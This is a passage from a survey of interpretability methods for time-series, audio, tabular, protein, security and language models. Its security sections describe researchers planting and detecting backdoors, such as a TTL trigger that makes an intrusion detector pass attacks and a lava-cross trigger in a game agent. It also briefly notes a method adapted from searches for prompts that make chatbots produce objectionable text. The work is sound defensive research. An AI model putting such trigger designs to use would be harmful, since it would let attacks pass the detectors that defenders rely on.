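In 729 experiments with nine methods, no method ranked first on every measure. Grad-CAM distinguished best between classes and was among the most faithful methods when the researchers replaced individual values, but it did comparatively badly when they replaced continuous stretches. Integrated gradients passed the sanity test but produced similar heatmaps for the most and least likely classes. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM often failed the sanity test, producing similar heatmaps for trained and randomised networks, as Adebayo and colleagues had found with photographs.

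Guided Grad-CAM shows why relying on a single score would be risky. Its heatmaps were very stable, but a method that always highlighted the same place would be perfectly stable and still useless. Only the sanity and sensitivity scores would reveal this.

Löffler and colleagues found that the data set affected the scores heavily and the network hardly at all, whereas Ismail and colleagues had found that the network mattered most. The two findings are probably compatible, because for classification Löffler and colleagues compared two convolutional designs and left out simple LSTMs, which had produced noisy or vanishing heatmaps in early trials.

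An engineer can't learn from any of these scores what a highlighted spike means. Schlegel and colleagues try to make up for this with a tool that lets people experiment. It makes a heatmap for every series in a data set and projects the heatmaps onto a scatter plot, so that series the network handles in similar ways appear close together. A user can change a series and see where the altered version appears on the plot and whether the prediction changes. Someone who suspects that a spike made the network predict a faulty pump can flatten the spike to check. The user doesn't need to know what a faulty pump's recording looks like to run this test, but does need to know it to judge whether the network is right to rely on the spike.

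### What neurons in a time-series network respond to

Network Dissection names neurons by comparing them with regions that people have labelled, but hardly any time series have such labels. *Interpreting Deep Temporal Neural Networks by Selective Visualization of Internally Activated Nodes* (Cho, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons by typical shapes instead of names.

For each neuron in a convolutional network, their program finds the activation level that the neuron exceeds only 5% of the time and collects every stretch of input that produced an activation above that level. It then sorts the stretches for the whole layer into 64 groups of similar shape and draws each group's average, with a band showing how much its members vary. In a network that recognises hand gestures from motion sensors, one neuron responded mainly to a W shape and was associated with one gesture.

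The band is important because an average can have a shape that appears in none of the stretches being averaged. If one stretch is (0, 1, 0, 0) and another is (0, 0, 1, 0), their average is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), a low, wide bump instead of a sharp spike. Viewers can tell from a wide band that the average may be misleading in this way.

To check the method, Cho and colleagues left the selected stretches unchanged, disturbed the rest of the input and measured how much the neuron's activations changed. The activations changed 10% to 21% less than when nothing was protected. They also usually changed slightly less than when the researchers protected the same number of points chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a network's output among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. These results support the method less than they seem to, because the selected stretches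 contain, by definition, all the input that the neuron's highest activations depend on, so protecting them guarantees that those activations stay the same. The test also doesn't measure whether the average shapes are good descriptions.

A newer approach names features without anyone having to look at a shape. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Chronos-T5-Large, a forecasting model with 710 million weights. Mishra then fed the model artificial series with known properties, such as a rising trend, a repeating season or a sudden jump, and named a feature after a property if the feature's activation correlated closely enough with it.

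Only 17.2% of the 49,152 features got a name. The share was nearly 60% in the last layer of the encoder, the half of the model that reads past values, but about 3% to 6% in the decoder, which produces the forecast. In a middle encoder layer, 1,024 features corresponded to upward jumps and only 45 to seasonality. Mishra suggests that the model relies more on abrupt changes than on repeating patterns, at least for the benchmark used.

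Mishra also switched off 392 features one at a time. The forecast got worse every time, which Mishra takes as proof that every feature tested is useful. The figures for the last encoder layer suggest another explanation. In the larger of two tests there, switching off any one of 200 features increased the error by almost the same amount, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03. Yet when Mishra switched off more and more of them together, the error barely changed, going from 3.59 to 3.58.

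Most of the increase in error probably came from replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect copy of them, which happens whichever feature is removed. If each feature contributed something of its own, the increases should have varied more, and removing all 200 should have done more damage than removing one. Running the model on the copy with no feature removed would show how much error the copy adds by itself. The result for the middle layer is more convincing, because removing one feature there increased the error by 38.61, while the median increase was only 1.26.

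This work is recent. Mishra knew of no earlier use of sparse autoencoders on a large general-purpose forecasting model. In November 2026, *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* stated that nobody had yet applied them to clinical models whose data are organised in both space and time.

### Turning sound into a picture

A digital recording is a long list of air pressure measurements, often thousands per second. A line plot of them shows where the sound is loud but very little about what the sound is, so researchers often convert the recording into a spectrogram. Software cuts the recording into short overlapping slices and calculates how strong each pitch is in each slice. It then places the results side by side to form a picture, with time running across, pitch running up and loudness shown as brightness.

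Researchers can apply tools developed for photographs to sound by turning it into spectrograms. In *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) turned recordings of spoken digits into spectrograms of 228 by 230 values and trimmed them to 227 by 227. They could then train a version of AlexNet, the network Krizhevsky and colleagues had used to win the ImageNet competition, and make heatmaps with LRP.

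Their study of speakers' gender is a good example of testing what a heatmap suggests. The heatmaps mostly highlighted low frequencies, so they suspected that the network was using the voice's basic pitch and the overtones just above it. They stretched or squeezed the spectrograms vertically to give men's voices the typical pitch of women's, and the reverse. Accuracy fell from 95.9% to 20.3%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the network was usually giving the opposite answer, as it should if it relied on pitch.

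The heatmaps for digit recognition were less helpful. They differed between digits, but Becker and colleagues couldn't easily connect the highlighted areas to speech sounds. Heatmaps for a second network, which worked directly on the raw measurements, were also hard to interpret. When the researchers set the 1% of measurements with the highest LRP scores to zero, the network's accuracy at recognising digits fell from 92.5% to 77%, compared with 92% when they chose the measurements at random. So the highlighted measurements did matter to the network's accuracy, but they appeared as points scattered along a jagged line, which doesn't show what features of the sound the network used.

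Sounds are harder to pick out in a spectrogram than objects are in a photograph. In a photograph, a cat hides the part of the sofa behind it, so most pixels belong to a single object. Sounds add together, so a bark and a siren can both contribute to the same spot in a spectrogram. A single vowel also appears as several separate bands. Recognising a sound from a spectrogram takes training. *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (2023) says that experts may be familiar with spectrograms but that other people can find them hard to interpret.

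Even an expert may have no distinct object to look for in a recording. *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice* (2024) points out that research on images mostly deals with clearly defined targets. In the paper's experiment with a network trained to detect a short burst of noise, the heatmap highlighted the burst. But whatever makes a voice sound artificial could be spread over the whole recording, and nobody could mark its location in advance.

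### Explanations to listen to

One solution is to turn the explanation back into sound. *Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a device that reports an alarm in a house where a dog is barking and a baby is crying. Hearing the alarm on its own would tell the owner more than seeing a highlighted patch of a spectrogram.

Their method treats a spectrogram X as a combination of a limited number of sound patterns:

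X ≈ WH

Each column of W is a pattern that specifies the strength of each pitch, and each row of H shows when one pattern is present and how loudly. The program learns the patterns in advance from the training recordings. A second network then takes the outputs of the classifier's hidden layers as input and simultaneously learns to produce an H that reconstructs the recording and to predict the classifier's answer from that same H. The patterns that contribute most to the predicted answer form the explanation.

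To make the explanation audible, the program keeps the selected patterns' share of each spot in the spectrogram, then converts the result back into sound. Suppose a spot has a strength of 8, and according to W and H, an alarm pattern contributes 3 units and a bark pattern contributes 1. The alarm's share is three quarters, so if only the alarm pattern is selected, the program keeps a strength of 6 there.

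The second network only imitates the classifier. On 50 kinds of everyday sound, the main version gave the same top answer as the classifier 65.7% of the time, so in about a third of cases it was explaining an answer different from its own. Removing the most inclusive selection of patterns from a recording typically lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, while removing the strictest selection lowered it by only 0.002. Removing the same number of random patterns had almost no effect. The explanations therefore contain something the classifier uses but does not usually depend on.

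Parekh and colleagues also asked 15 people to compare explanations from the new method with those from SLIME, an earlier method that switches segments of a recording on and off, using recordings from noise sensors in New York. Listeners preferred the new method for music, dogs and alert signals, and SLIME for machinery impacts. They showed no clear preference between the methods for the other sounds.

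The listeners rated how well each explanation matched the part of the recording that belonged to the predicted class, and the researchers had chosen only recordings in which that class was audible. The ratings therefore favour explanations that isolate the dog when the network predicts "dog", even if the network had reacted to traffic noise. *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (2024) reports that its explanations got better ratings than those of Parekh and colleagues. Its ratings also came from 15 people, but they were asked to consider audio quality as well, so it is hard to know whether they gave higher ratings for better explanations or for cleaner audio.

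An explanation played as sound can be as convincing as a picture, even when it is wrong. In *Explainable Acoustic Scene Classification*, Bicer, Götz and colleagues (2022) turned heatmaps into filters that let through only the parts of a recording that had contributed to the decision. They report that people can interpret the result by ear. But some of the heatmaps came from guided backpropagation, whose output hardly depends on what a network has learned. If a filter mostly preserves the sounds that stand out in the recording, the result will sound sensible regardless of how the network made its decision.

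Listening is still a good option when the input is a sound. Becker and colleagues later made audible versions of their heatmaps, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret than the visual ones. The main drawback is that listening takes longer.

### Putting names to neurons in audio networks

The audio methods described so far explain a single answer by pointing to part of the input. According to *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026), most audio methods still do this and don't explain what hidden neurons represent.

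*AND* (Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) adapted Network Dissection for sound. The image versions depend on other networks that can outline objects or match pictures to words. The equivalents for sound were weaker because they had learned from smaller data sets, so Wu and colleagues worked mostly with text. One model writes a caption for every clip in a collection. For each neuron, a language model summarises what the captions of the most strongly activating clips have in common, and the program deletes anything that also applies to the clips that activate the neuron least. For example, if every clip is a clear recording, the program deletes "clear" because it doesn't help explain what activates the neuron.

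Each output neuron stands for a known class, so the program's names for these neurons are easy to check. Choosing from the 50 classes, the program correctly named all 50 output neurons in one network, but only 76% and 58% in two networks that classified sounds less accurately.

Summaries of hidden neurons can't be checked against a right answer. Wu and colleagues first paid members of the public to write descriptions, but the results were unsatisfactory, probably because it is hard to put into words what a group of sounds has in common. So they rated the summaries themselves, for 120 neurons with five clips each. The average score was a modest 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, even though the raters had designed the system.

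They also deleted the neurons whose descriptions mentioned a particular sound. In the network where this worked best, the score for that sound fell by 10.7 and the scores for other sounds fell by 6.8. The descriptions are therefore at least partly accurate about what the neurons do. But each deletion removed about 2,800 neurons on average, and most of the damage was not specific to the sound.

Sparse autoencoders give researchers smaller units to name. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained them on Whisper, which transcribes speech, and HuBERT, which learns from speech without transcripts. They found features for laughter, whispering, and the beginning and end of speech. They identified some features by checking which ones coincided with existing labels, and others by joining the moments of audio when a feature was active and running a captioning model on the result.

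Captions can be too general. One feature responded to the sound "ba", but its automatic caption was "a man is speaking". Aparin and colleagues attribute this to the captioning model, which was trained mainly on music and other non-speech sounds. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise says that audio models can't yet describe features as well as language models describe text features. *AR&D* (2026) applies the same combination of representative clips and captions to language models that accept sound, so it probably has the same weakness.

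Some features may also belong to the particular autoencoder rather than to the network. Aparin and colleagues trained autoencoders twice from different random starting points and report that more than half of the features reappeared. In HuBERT, this holds for the later layers. By their counts, about 70% of the 6,144 features reappeared in layer 10 and 51% in layer 12, but only 7% did in layer 1. A name for a layer 1 feature may therefore describe something that another training run would not produce.

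The strongest evidence that the features are useful comes from changing them. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the 100 features that best predicted this error, and the share of non-speech recordings that Whisper classified as speech fell from 37% to 11%. Errors in transcribing real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5% of words. A stronger adjustment removed nearly all the false detections but raised transcription errors to 98.4% of words. Aparin and colleagues measured false detections by Whisper's own estimate of whether anyone was speaking, not by counting invented words, so the benefit to users could be larger or smaller. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) has since applied the same kind of technique to this problem.

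### Tables

Tables seem easier to explain because every column has a name. If a bank's network uses income and late payments to estimate the risk that a customer will not repay a loan, an explanation can list how much each column contributed to the estimate.

The Shapley value is a common way to calculate this. The program starts with a typical customer's values, replaces them one column at a time with those of the customer in question, and records how the answer changes. Because the order of replacement can affect these changes, the program averages them over different orders.

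Suppose the estimated risk is 10% for a typical customer, 20% with this customer's low income, 30% with this customer's late payments, and 60% with both. If income changes first, it adds 10 percentage points and the late payments add 40. If the late payments change first, they add 20 points and income adds 30. Averaged over the two orders, income contributes 20 points and late payments contribute 30, which together account for the increase from 10% to 60%.

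Such scores probably replaced pictures of neurons for tables because a row of a table has no recognisable shape, as a photograph does. Activation maximisation might produce an artificial row describing a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. The total variation penalty used for photographs wouldn't help, because the difference between a customer's age and the number of late payments in the next column is meaningless.

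However, the scores don't explain what happens inside the network. In the example, the two columns together add more than the sum of their separate effects, so the network combines them somewhere, but the final scores of 20 and 30 don't show this.

The rows of a table that activate a neuron most strongly can suggest what it detects. Suppose that each row is a customer, and that 80 of a neuron's top 100 customers have both a low income and late payments, compared with 5% of all customers. The neuron may detect that combination. But if most of these customers are also under 25, it may be responding to age instead. If the three properties nearly always occur together, looking at more rows won't settle the question, but changing the age in some rows and recording the activation would.

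People can interpret a table without any picture, as long as they understand its columns. In *Towards Interpretability in Audio and Visual Affective Machine Learning*, which covers networks that recognise emotions, Johnson, Hakobyan and Drimalla (2023) argue that measurements of facial movements, such as a raised eyebrow, make sense to most people, while long lists of automatically extracted numbers may not make sense to anyone. A table with columns named "component 1" to "component 300" is no easier to interpret than an activation vector.

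### Checking features against known biology

Proteins are chains of amino acids, which biologists write as long strings of letters. Few people could tell what part of a protein does by reading its letters, but biologists have spent decades recording which parts of many proteins bind to metals, cross cell membranes or do other jobs. Researchers can compare a feature with these records as Network Dissection compares a neuron with labelled pixels.

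For example, a feature might be active at 50 positions in a collection of proteins. If 40 of these are among the 80 positions known to bind zinc, 80% of the feature's active positions are known zinc-binding sites, and the feature covers half of the known sites. A computer can make this comparison for thousands of features and known functions without anyone looking at a protein. It then needs to check the best matches on proteins it didn't use to find them, because with so many combinations some will match by chance.

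Aparin and colleagues cite two studies, by Simon and Zou in 2024 and by Gujral and others in 2025, that applied sparse autoencoders to language models trained on proteins and found features that matched biological records. These matches are stronger evidence than a person's impression of nine examples, because the biologists who made the records had no stake in the result. They still don't show that the model uses the feature for its predictions. Testing that requires changing the feature. The ten positions outside the known zinc sites could be mistakes by the model or binding sites that nobody has recorded yet.

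### Explanations for people who can't see the picture

*Audio Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field, says that most current methods provide visual or textual explanations. *Towards Sonification in Multimodal and User-friendly Explainable Artificial Intelligence* argues that sound could also help explain systems whose input isn't sound. A pump's vibration recording suits this because software can play it through a loudspeaker and make the seconds most important to the model's output louder. A mechanic who couldn't interpret a chart of the vibration might recognise a worn bearing by its sound.

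Text may be more useful than a picture to someone who can't see a screen. Software can read out the Shapley values for a loan decision, a neuron's description from *AND* or the words in a phone call that most affected the result, and the listener gets the same information as a sighted reader. A heatmap is harder to convert to speech, because "the top left of the image was important" leaves out what is there. A raised heatmap would have the same problem unless the photograph under it were also recognisable by touch. A person or another network has to name the highlighted object first, and any mistake in the name becomes part of the explanation.

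## How are security models inspected when their data cannot be seen?

A trigger such as a patch stuck on a road sign is obvious in a photograph, and researchers used pictures of road signs, faces and handwritten digits to develop most visual tools for finding backdoors. Many security networks process other data, such as internet traffic records, program bytes or server logs. A trigger in a traffic record could be one number among 121 that looks no stranger than the rest. Someone has to find that number and then decide whether it should affect the network's answer.

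### Finding a backdoor in traffic records

An intrusion detection system raises an alarm when traffic on a computer network looks like an attack. Its input is often Netflow data, in which each record summarises a connection by its duration, ports, amount of data sent and similar figures. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues planted backdoors in a small detector that reads such records, then tested a method for finding them.

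They chose the time to live (TTL) as the trigger. The TTL is a number in every packet that limits how many routers can pass the packet on, and a sender can easily change it. The highest TTL in a record was normally between 62 and 64. They set this value to 66 in 1% of the records and labelled the malicious ones among these as benign. The trained detector caught 91% of ordinary attacks but only 5% of attacks with the trigger. Overall accuracy was still 97.8% with the trigger in every record, because attacks were so rare in the data.

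The method starts by calculating how much each feature of a record contributes to the answer. The detector's hidden neurons output zero for negative sums, like those in the four-pixel classifier. For any one record, some neurons are therefore inactive, and the rest of the network amounts to a weighted sum of the record's features. The contribution of feature j to the answer for record i is

φᵢⱼ = βᵢⱼ · xᵢⱼ

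where x is the feature's value and β is its weight in that sum. Suppose that the program stores the TTL as its distance from 64, so ordinary values run from −2 to 0 and the trigger is 2. One hidden neuron computes max(0, TTL), and the network adds −8 times its activation to the score for "malicious". In ordinary records the neuron is inactive, so β and the contribution are both 0. With the trigger, β is −8 and the contribution is −16, which could outweigh many signs of an attack.

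Software then condenses each record's 121 contributions with a variant of PCA and finds dense groups of records with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of groups in advance and can leave stray records out. The largest group serves as the standard for normal traffic. For every other group, the program takes each feature's average contribution, subtracts the average in the largest group and squares the result. An analyst then looks for suspicious patterns in the values of the features with the largest differences. Activation clustering, which groups inputs by their activations in the last hidden layer, doesn't show which features set a group apart.

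Høyheim and colleagues applied this to records that the detector had labelled benign and found two clusters, which differed most in the feature recording the highest TTL. All 3,233 records in the smaller cluster had the value 66, compared with three of more than 38,000 in the larger one. An analyst would know that this value is a poor reason to call traffic harmless, and could test whether the detector relies on it by inserting 66 into records of known attacks.

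A second backdoor required a highest TTL of 66 and a lowest TTL of 61. Both features again topped the list, but 12% of the records with the trigger (430 of 3,573) were in the larger cluster. Triggers spread over more features may be harder to find.

To remove the backdoors, the researchers zeroed the weights that carried the TTL features into the first hidden layer in the suspicious cluster. Without retraining, the detector then caught 90% to 91% of attacks, with or without the trigger.

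These were fairly easy tests. No ordinary record had a TTL of 66, so a simple count of the values under each label might have exposed the trigger. The data came from simulated attacks on one small company, and Høyheim and colleagues did not compare their method with others. Like activation clustering, their method needs data that contains the trigger. It also can't distinguish a planted backdoor from an accidental pattern in the training data, so the analyst has to know what normal traffic looks like.

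### A trigger made of ordinary parts

An attacker can avoid unusual values by using a trigger made of ordinary things in a very rare arrangement. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, planted such triggers in agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards.

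In the video game Breakout, the trigger was a tile missing from a place where the rules would not leave a gap. An existing defence filters out whatever doesn't fit the patterns in clean screens. It removed a white square from the corner of the screen but did not restore the missing tile.

The researchers looked inside an agent in a simpler game, where it has to cross a grid to a goal without stepping on lava. Each round has a river of lava in a random position and a short row of three extra lava squares. When the row and the river form a cross, which is the trigger, the backdoored agent walks into the lava. A person can see the grid, but the cross would not look wrong to them. Without the trigger, the backdoored agent did as well as a clean one, at about 95%.

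Vyas and colleagues recorded the activity of the 256 neurons in the part of the network that chooses actions, taking 3,682 samples with the goal in view and 3,219 with the trigger in view. The goal was a sensible comparison because the agent had learned to expect a similar reward from both. A 16 by 16 heatmap, with one square per neuron, showed neurons that responded more strongly to the trigger in red and those that responded more strongly to the goal in blue. Some neurons were much more active for the trigger, while others hardly differed.

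The researchers tested each neuron with the Mann-Whitney U-test, which compares every activation from one set with every activation from the other and counts how often the first is higher. If the trigger makes no difference, this should happen about half the time. Many neurons differed significantly at the usual 5% level. But with nearly 12 million pairs per neuron, the test can detect tiny differences, and some of these neurons barely differed. About 13 of the 256 neurons would also reach significance by chance if the trigger had no effect. The test is therefore better evidence that the trigger leaves a trace than that particular neurons are responsible.

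The detector works without identifying those neurons. From 10,000 rounds without triggers, it learns the normal range of each neuron it monitors, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. It then counts the activations outside these ranges and raises an alarm if there are too many. The best version caught 92% of rounds with a trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of clean ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of triggers caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.94 out of 1.

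This result is impressive for such a simple program, but Vyas and colleagues found the best settings by comparing results on rounds with triggers, which a defender wouldn't have. False alarms could also be a problem in practice. If a trigger appeared once in 10,000 rounds, the detector would raise about 300 false alarms for each real one.

### Drawing malware as a picture

Another approach is to turn the data into a picture. In 2011 Nataraj and others converted malicious programs into grey-scale images and noticed that images of programs from the same family, which share code or a common origin, often had similar textures. A program file is a list of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. Software draws each byte as a pixel, from black for 0 to white for 255, and fills the image row by row. Researchers can then use networks designed for photographs, along with Grad-CAM and other heatmap methods.

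Only some neighbouring pixels in the resulting layout are neighbouring bytes in the file. If the image is 224 pixels wide, the pixels to the left and right of byte 1,000 are bytes 999 and 1,001, its neighbours in the file. The pixels above and below it are bytes 776 and 1,224, which are there only because of the chosen width. At a width of 256, they would be bytes 744 and 1,256. The last byte of one row and the first byte of the next are neighbours in the file but appear at opposite edges of the image.

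*Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017) argues that arranging a program's bytes as an image misleads a convolutional network. A filter of three by three pixels covers three runs of three bytes that are far apart in the program, and treats them as if they were related in a fixed way. When the researchers tried filters with gaps on the raw bytes, their network did worse. *Malware Classification Based on Image Segmentation* (2024) likewise attributes several problems with malware images to programs being one-dimensional sequences, and notes that the choice of image width directly affects the network.

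Drawing bytes as shades of grey can also mislead. In the machine code of most PCs, byte 116 can mean "jump if equal" and byte 117 the opposite, "jump if not equal", but no viewer could tell the two greys apart. *High-resolution Image-based Malware Classification using Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) identifies shrinking a large image to fit a standard network as a source of lost information. Shrinking may also blend neighbouring bytes. For example, averaging 116 with 195, which can mean "return", gives about 156, the code for an unrelated instruction.

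The picture does show the broad structure of the file. Empty stretches appear as flat areas and compressed or encrypted ones as static, and their vertical position shows roughly how far into the file they are. This seems to be enough for some tasks. In *Through the Static*, Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti (2025) rebuilt six published image networks, which identified malware families with 94% to 99% accuracy on three data sets.

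### What analysts learn from the heatmaps

Brosolo and colleagues averaged the heatmaps for each malware family and used the bright areas to decide which parts of the files to examine. For the Elkern family, the bright areas were the header at the start of the file and a section of resources near the end. In that section they found text showing that the program was written in the Delphi programming language. This is a real clue, but harmless Delphi programs would contain it too.

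For another family, Expiro, the heatmap highlighted the end of a compressed section, where the bytes formed an unusual repeating pattern. Brosolo and colleagues suggest using this pattern as a signature, although it would be useful only if it were rare in other programs. A bright area in the Vflooder family fell between two sections and had no obvious explanation. Two closely related Swizzor variants produced similar heatmaps with no clear bright areas, which fits the networks' difficulty in telling them apart.

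The heatmaps also helped to explain a mistake. The heatmap for one program from the WBNA family had bright areas in unusual places, and the program's code section was very different from the family's usual one. In each case, the heatmap saved time by narrowing the search, but the analyst learned something only by going back to the file.

Where the search starts may depend on the network. Two of the networks recognised the AntiFW.b family mainly from the upper part of the image, while a third relied on another area. All three heatmaps could be correct, because each describes a different network, but none of them shows the single distinguishing mark of the family.

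The heatmaps are also coarse. With a seven-by-seven grid on an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 rows and 32 columns. A bright cell therefore marks 32 separate runs of 32 bytes, spread over about 7,000 bytes of the file, rather than one continuous piece of the program.

Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026), in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, tested whether other layouts work better. They turned 17,000 programs from 17 families into images using eight layouts and trained a network on each layout. Some layouts follow a Hilbert curve, a winding line that keeps nearby bytes close together in the image. Others ignore position and show how often each pair of byte values occurs consecutively.

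To measure faithfulness, they hid the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, a tenth of the image at a time, and recorded the network's average confidence in the correct family. They also did the reverse, revealing these pixels first on a blank image. The score is the second average minus the first. For stability, they added slight noise to the image and compared the old and new rankings of the pixels, with 1 meaning no change. Half of the layouts are shown here:

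| Layout | Accuracy | Faithfulness | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey-scale rows | 59.2% | 0.056 | 0.934 |
| Local randomness of bytes, on a Hilbert curve | 68.8% | 0.121 | 0.818 |
| Byte pairs, in a circular layout | 60.9% | 0.229 | 0.687 |
| Spiral, with the most informative bytes in the centre | 48.9% | 0.081 | 0.547 |

The usual grey-scale rows produced heatmaps that hardly changed with noise but were among the least faithful, so an analyst would be wrong to trust them for their consistency. The most faithful heatmaps came from byte pairs in a circular layout, but a bright spot in one of these represents a combination of two byte values rather than a location in the file, so an analyst can't use it to decide where in the file to look.

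In Bhavikatti and Stamp's results, the two most accurate layouts were also the two most faithful, and the rank correlation between accuracy and faithfulness across all eight layouts is about 0.79. These results seem to contradict their conclusion that accuracy and faithfulness don't go together.

The two studies disagree about HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies gradients and activations at each position instead of averaging the gradients first. Brosolo and colleagues found it clearly better than Grad-CAM, but Bhavikatti and Stamp found almost no difference and attributed this to the small grid. A more likely reason is that their network averages each grid before its final layers. This makes the gradient the same at every position, so the two methods give the same result.

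Both studies also used heatmaps to improve classification, but these results need caution. Bhavikatti and Stamp reached a record 77.7% on their data set partly by training on images overlaid with heatmaps. They computed each heatmap for the program's true family, so the test images contained information about the answer. Brosolo and colleagues hid the parts of each image that their heatmaps marked as unimportant, which raised another network's F1 score by two to nine points. Their masks differed between families, so if they masked the test images in the same way, the shape of a mask could have revealed the family.

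### Which explanation methods suit security data?

Many neural networks used for security take lists of features, code or raw bytes as input, without converting them to images. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six explanation methods on four such networks. Two of the networks detected malicious Android apps, one detected malicious PDF files and one looked for security flaws in source code.

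Of the six methods, plain gradients, integrated gradients and LRP use the network's weights, while LIME, SHAP and LEMNA use only its outputs. These last three switch off random features of the input many times and fit a simpler model to the results. SHAP fits that model to approximate Shapley values, and LEMNA's developers designed it for security.

Warnecke and colleagues removed the highest-ranked features step by step and recorded the network's remaining confidence in its original answer. They also ran each method several times on the same input and measured how much the lists of top features overlapped. These are averages over the four networks:

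| Method | Remaining confidence (lower is better) | Overlap between runs | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 1.000 | 0.3 seconds |
| LRP | 0.454 | 1.000 | 0.05 seconds |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.353 | 0.2 seconds |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.005 seconds |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.289 | 3 minutes |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.279 | 4.8 seconds |

Integrated gradients and LRP did best overall, although integrated gradients had given mixed results in the random-weights test on photographs. Testing by removing features has a weakness, because an app with features deleted may be unlike any the network was trained on.

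The methods that switch off features often failed on harmless apps. Removing the signs of malice from a malicious app makes it look harmless, but removing features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious, so the network's output hardly changes and the methods can't tell which features mattered. This affected more than 65% of the samples in one of the Android data sets.

The length of an explanation matters more here than with photographs. A person can take in a whole heatmap at once, but one of the Android networks processes up to 520,000 instructions per app. For one malicious app, LRP marked 14 instructions as clearly relevant, while LEMNA marked 2,048. Warnecke and colleagues used short explanations like LRP's to find the code that one malware family uses to intercept text messages and calls.

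The networks also used features that had nothing to do with security. The PDF network, for example, was influenced by the number of US letter-sized boxes in a document. It relied heavily on JavaScript, which appeared in 88% of the malicious files and 6% of the harmless ones. JavaScript is a more sensible feature to use, but an attacker might escape detection by avoiding or disguising it.

In *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning in security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) trained a model based on decision trees to recognise traffic from infected computers. SHAP ranked a connection's start time among the most important features, so they tested its effect by moving one harmless connection's start time back four weeks. The model's prediction changed from malicious, with 65% confidence, to benign, with 94% confidence. The model had partly learned when the infected computers were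 recorded. Without the start time and another misleading feature, its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, fell from 86.4% to 74.4%. The lower figure is probably a better guide to its accuracy on new traffic.

SHAP and LIME disagreed on about a quarter of the top three features across 140 connections. Nadeem and colleagues found that either could mislead an analyst who didn't know how it worked. In one case, SHAP showed that the model had relied on certain values, but the researchers learned why only by checking the training data, where those values occurred almost exclusively in malicious traffic.

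They warn in their review that "Visualization is not equivalent to effective explanation." One of their examples is a tool that lets malware analysts explore about 100 decision trees at once, which doesn't make the model much easier to understand. Only 14% of the work they reviewed included a user study, and the median study had eight participants. A separate review, *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics for Interpretability, Trustworthiness, and Usability* (2022), notes that some explanation methods don't suit the networks common in security, many of which are not convolutional.

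Pictures can still work well when the data is readable. Some malware generates large numbers of domain names for contacting its operators, and neural networks are used to recognise these names. In *False Sense of Security* (2023), researchers computed the importance of every character, used software to group similar explanations, and then reviewed the groups by eye, with helpful characters in green and unhelpful ones in red. They found several possible biases, some of which also affected detectors presented at leading security conferences, and ran experiments to measure how much each one mattered.

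## How are the internals of language models presented?

The input to a language model is text, which people can read much more easily than traffic records or program bytes. But activation maximisation depends on changing the input in tiny steps, which is possible with the brightness of a pixel but not with text. Researchers have adapted the method to text with some success, but they mostly use other ways to present a language model's internals. The newest produce prose instead of pictures.

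### Why activation maximisation is awkward for text

A program can't make the word "dog" slightly more like "wolf" in the way it can make a pixel slightly lighter. Language models do represent each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that can change gradually, but almost none of the possible lists correspond to a token.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, x and y. "Dog" is (1, 0), "wolf" is (0, 1), and a neuron's activation is max(0, x + y − 1). The search moves in small steps to (1, 1), where the activation is 1. No token has that embedding, and the two nearest tokens, "dog" and "wolf", both give an activation of 0.

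In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) avoid this by searching through whole tokens. Their program starts with 12 random tokens and uses derivatives to estimate which replacements would raise the activation most. It then tries some of them and keeps the best. They adapted the method from one for finding prompts that make chatbots produce objectionable text.

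A search for the highest activation alone produces gibberish, because very few sequences of tokens are ordinary language. The program therefore maximises

activation − λ × average surprise

where the surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it after the preceding tokens. A higher λ favours more natural text.

In one test, researchers searched for prompts that would make Pythia-12B, an open language model, predict the word "dog". The fairly natural prompt "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" made "dog" narrowly the most likely next word. ("Animaux" is French for "animals".) The most effective prompt was a string of word fragments and punctuation that began with "canine".

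Another search found a neuron that responds to phrases that introduce examples, including the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". It responded especially strongly to odd combinations such as "ie for example", which would rarely appear in ordinary text. However, many unrelated prompts also produced activations below about 5. Across 60 runs, the highest activation found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could have missed the neuron's main role.

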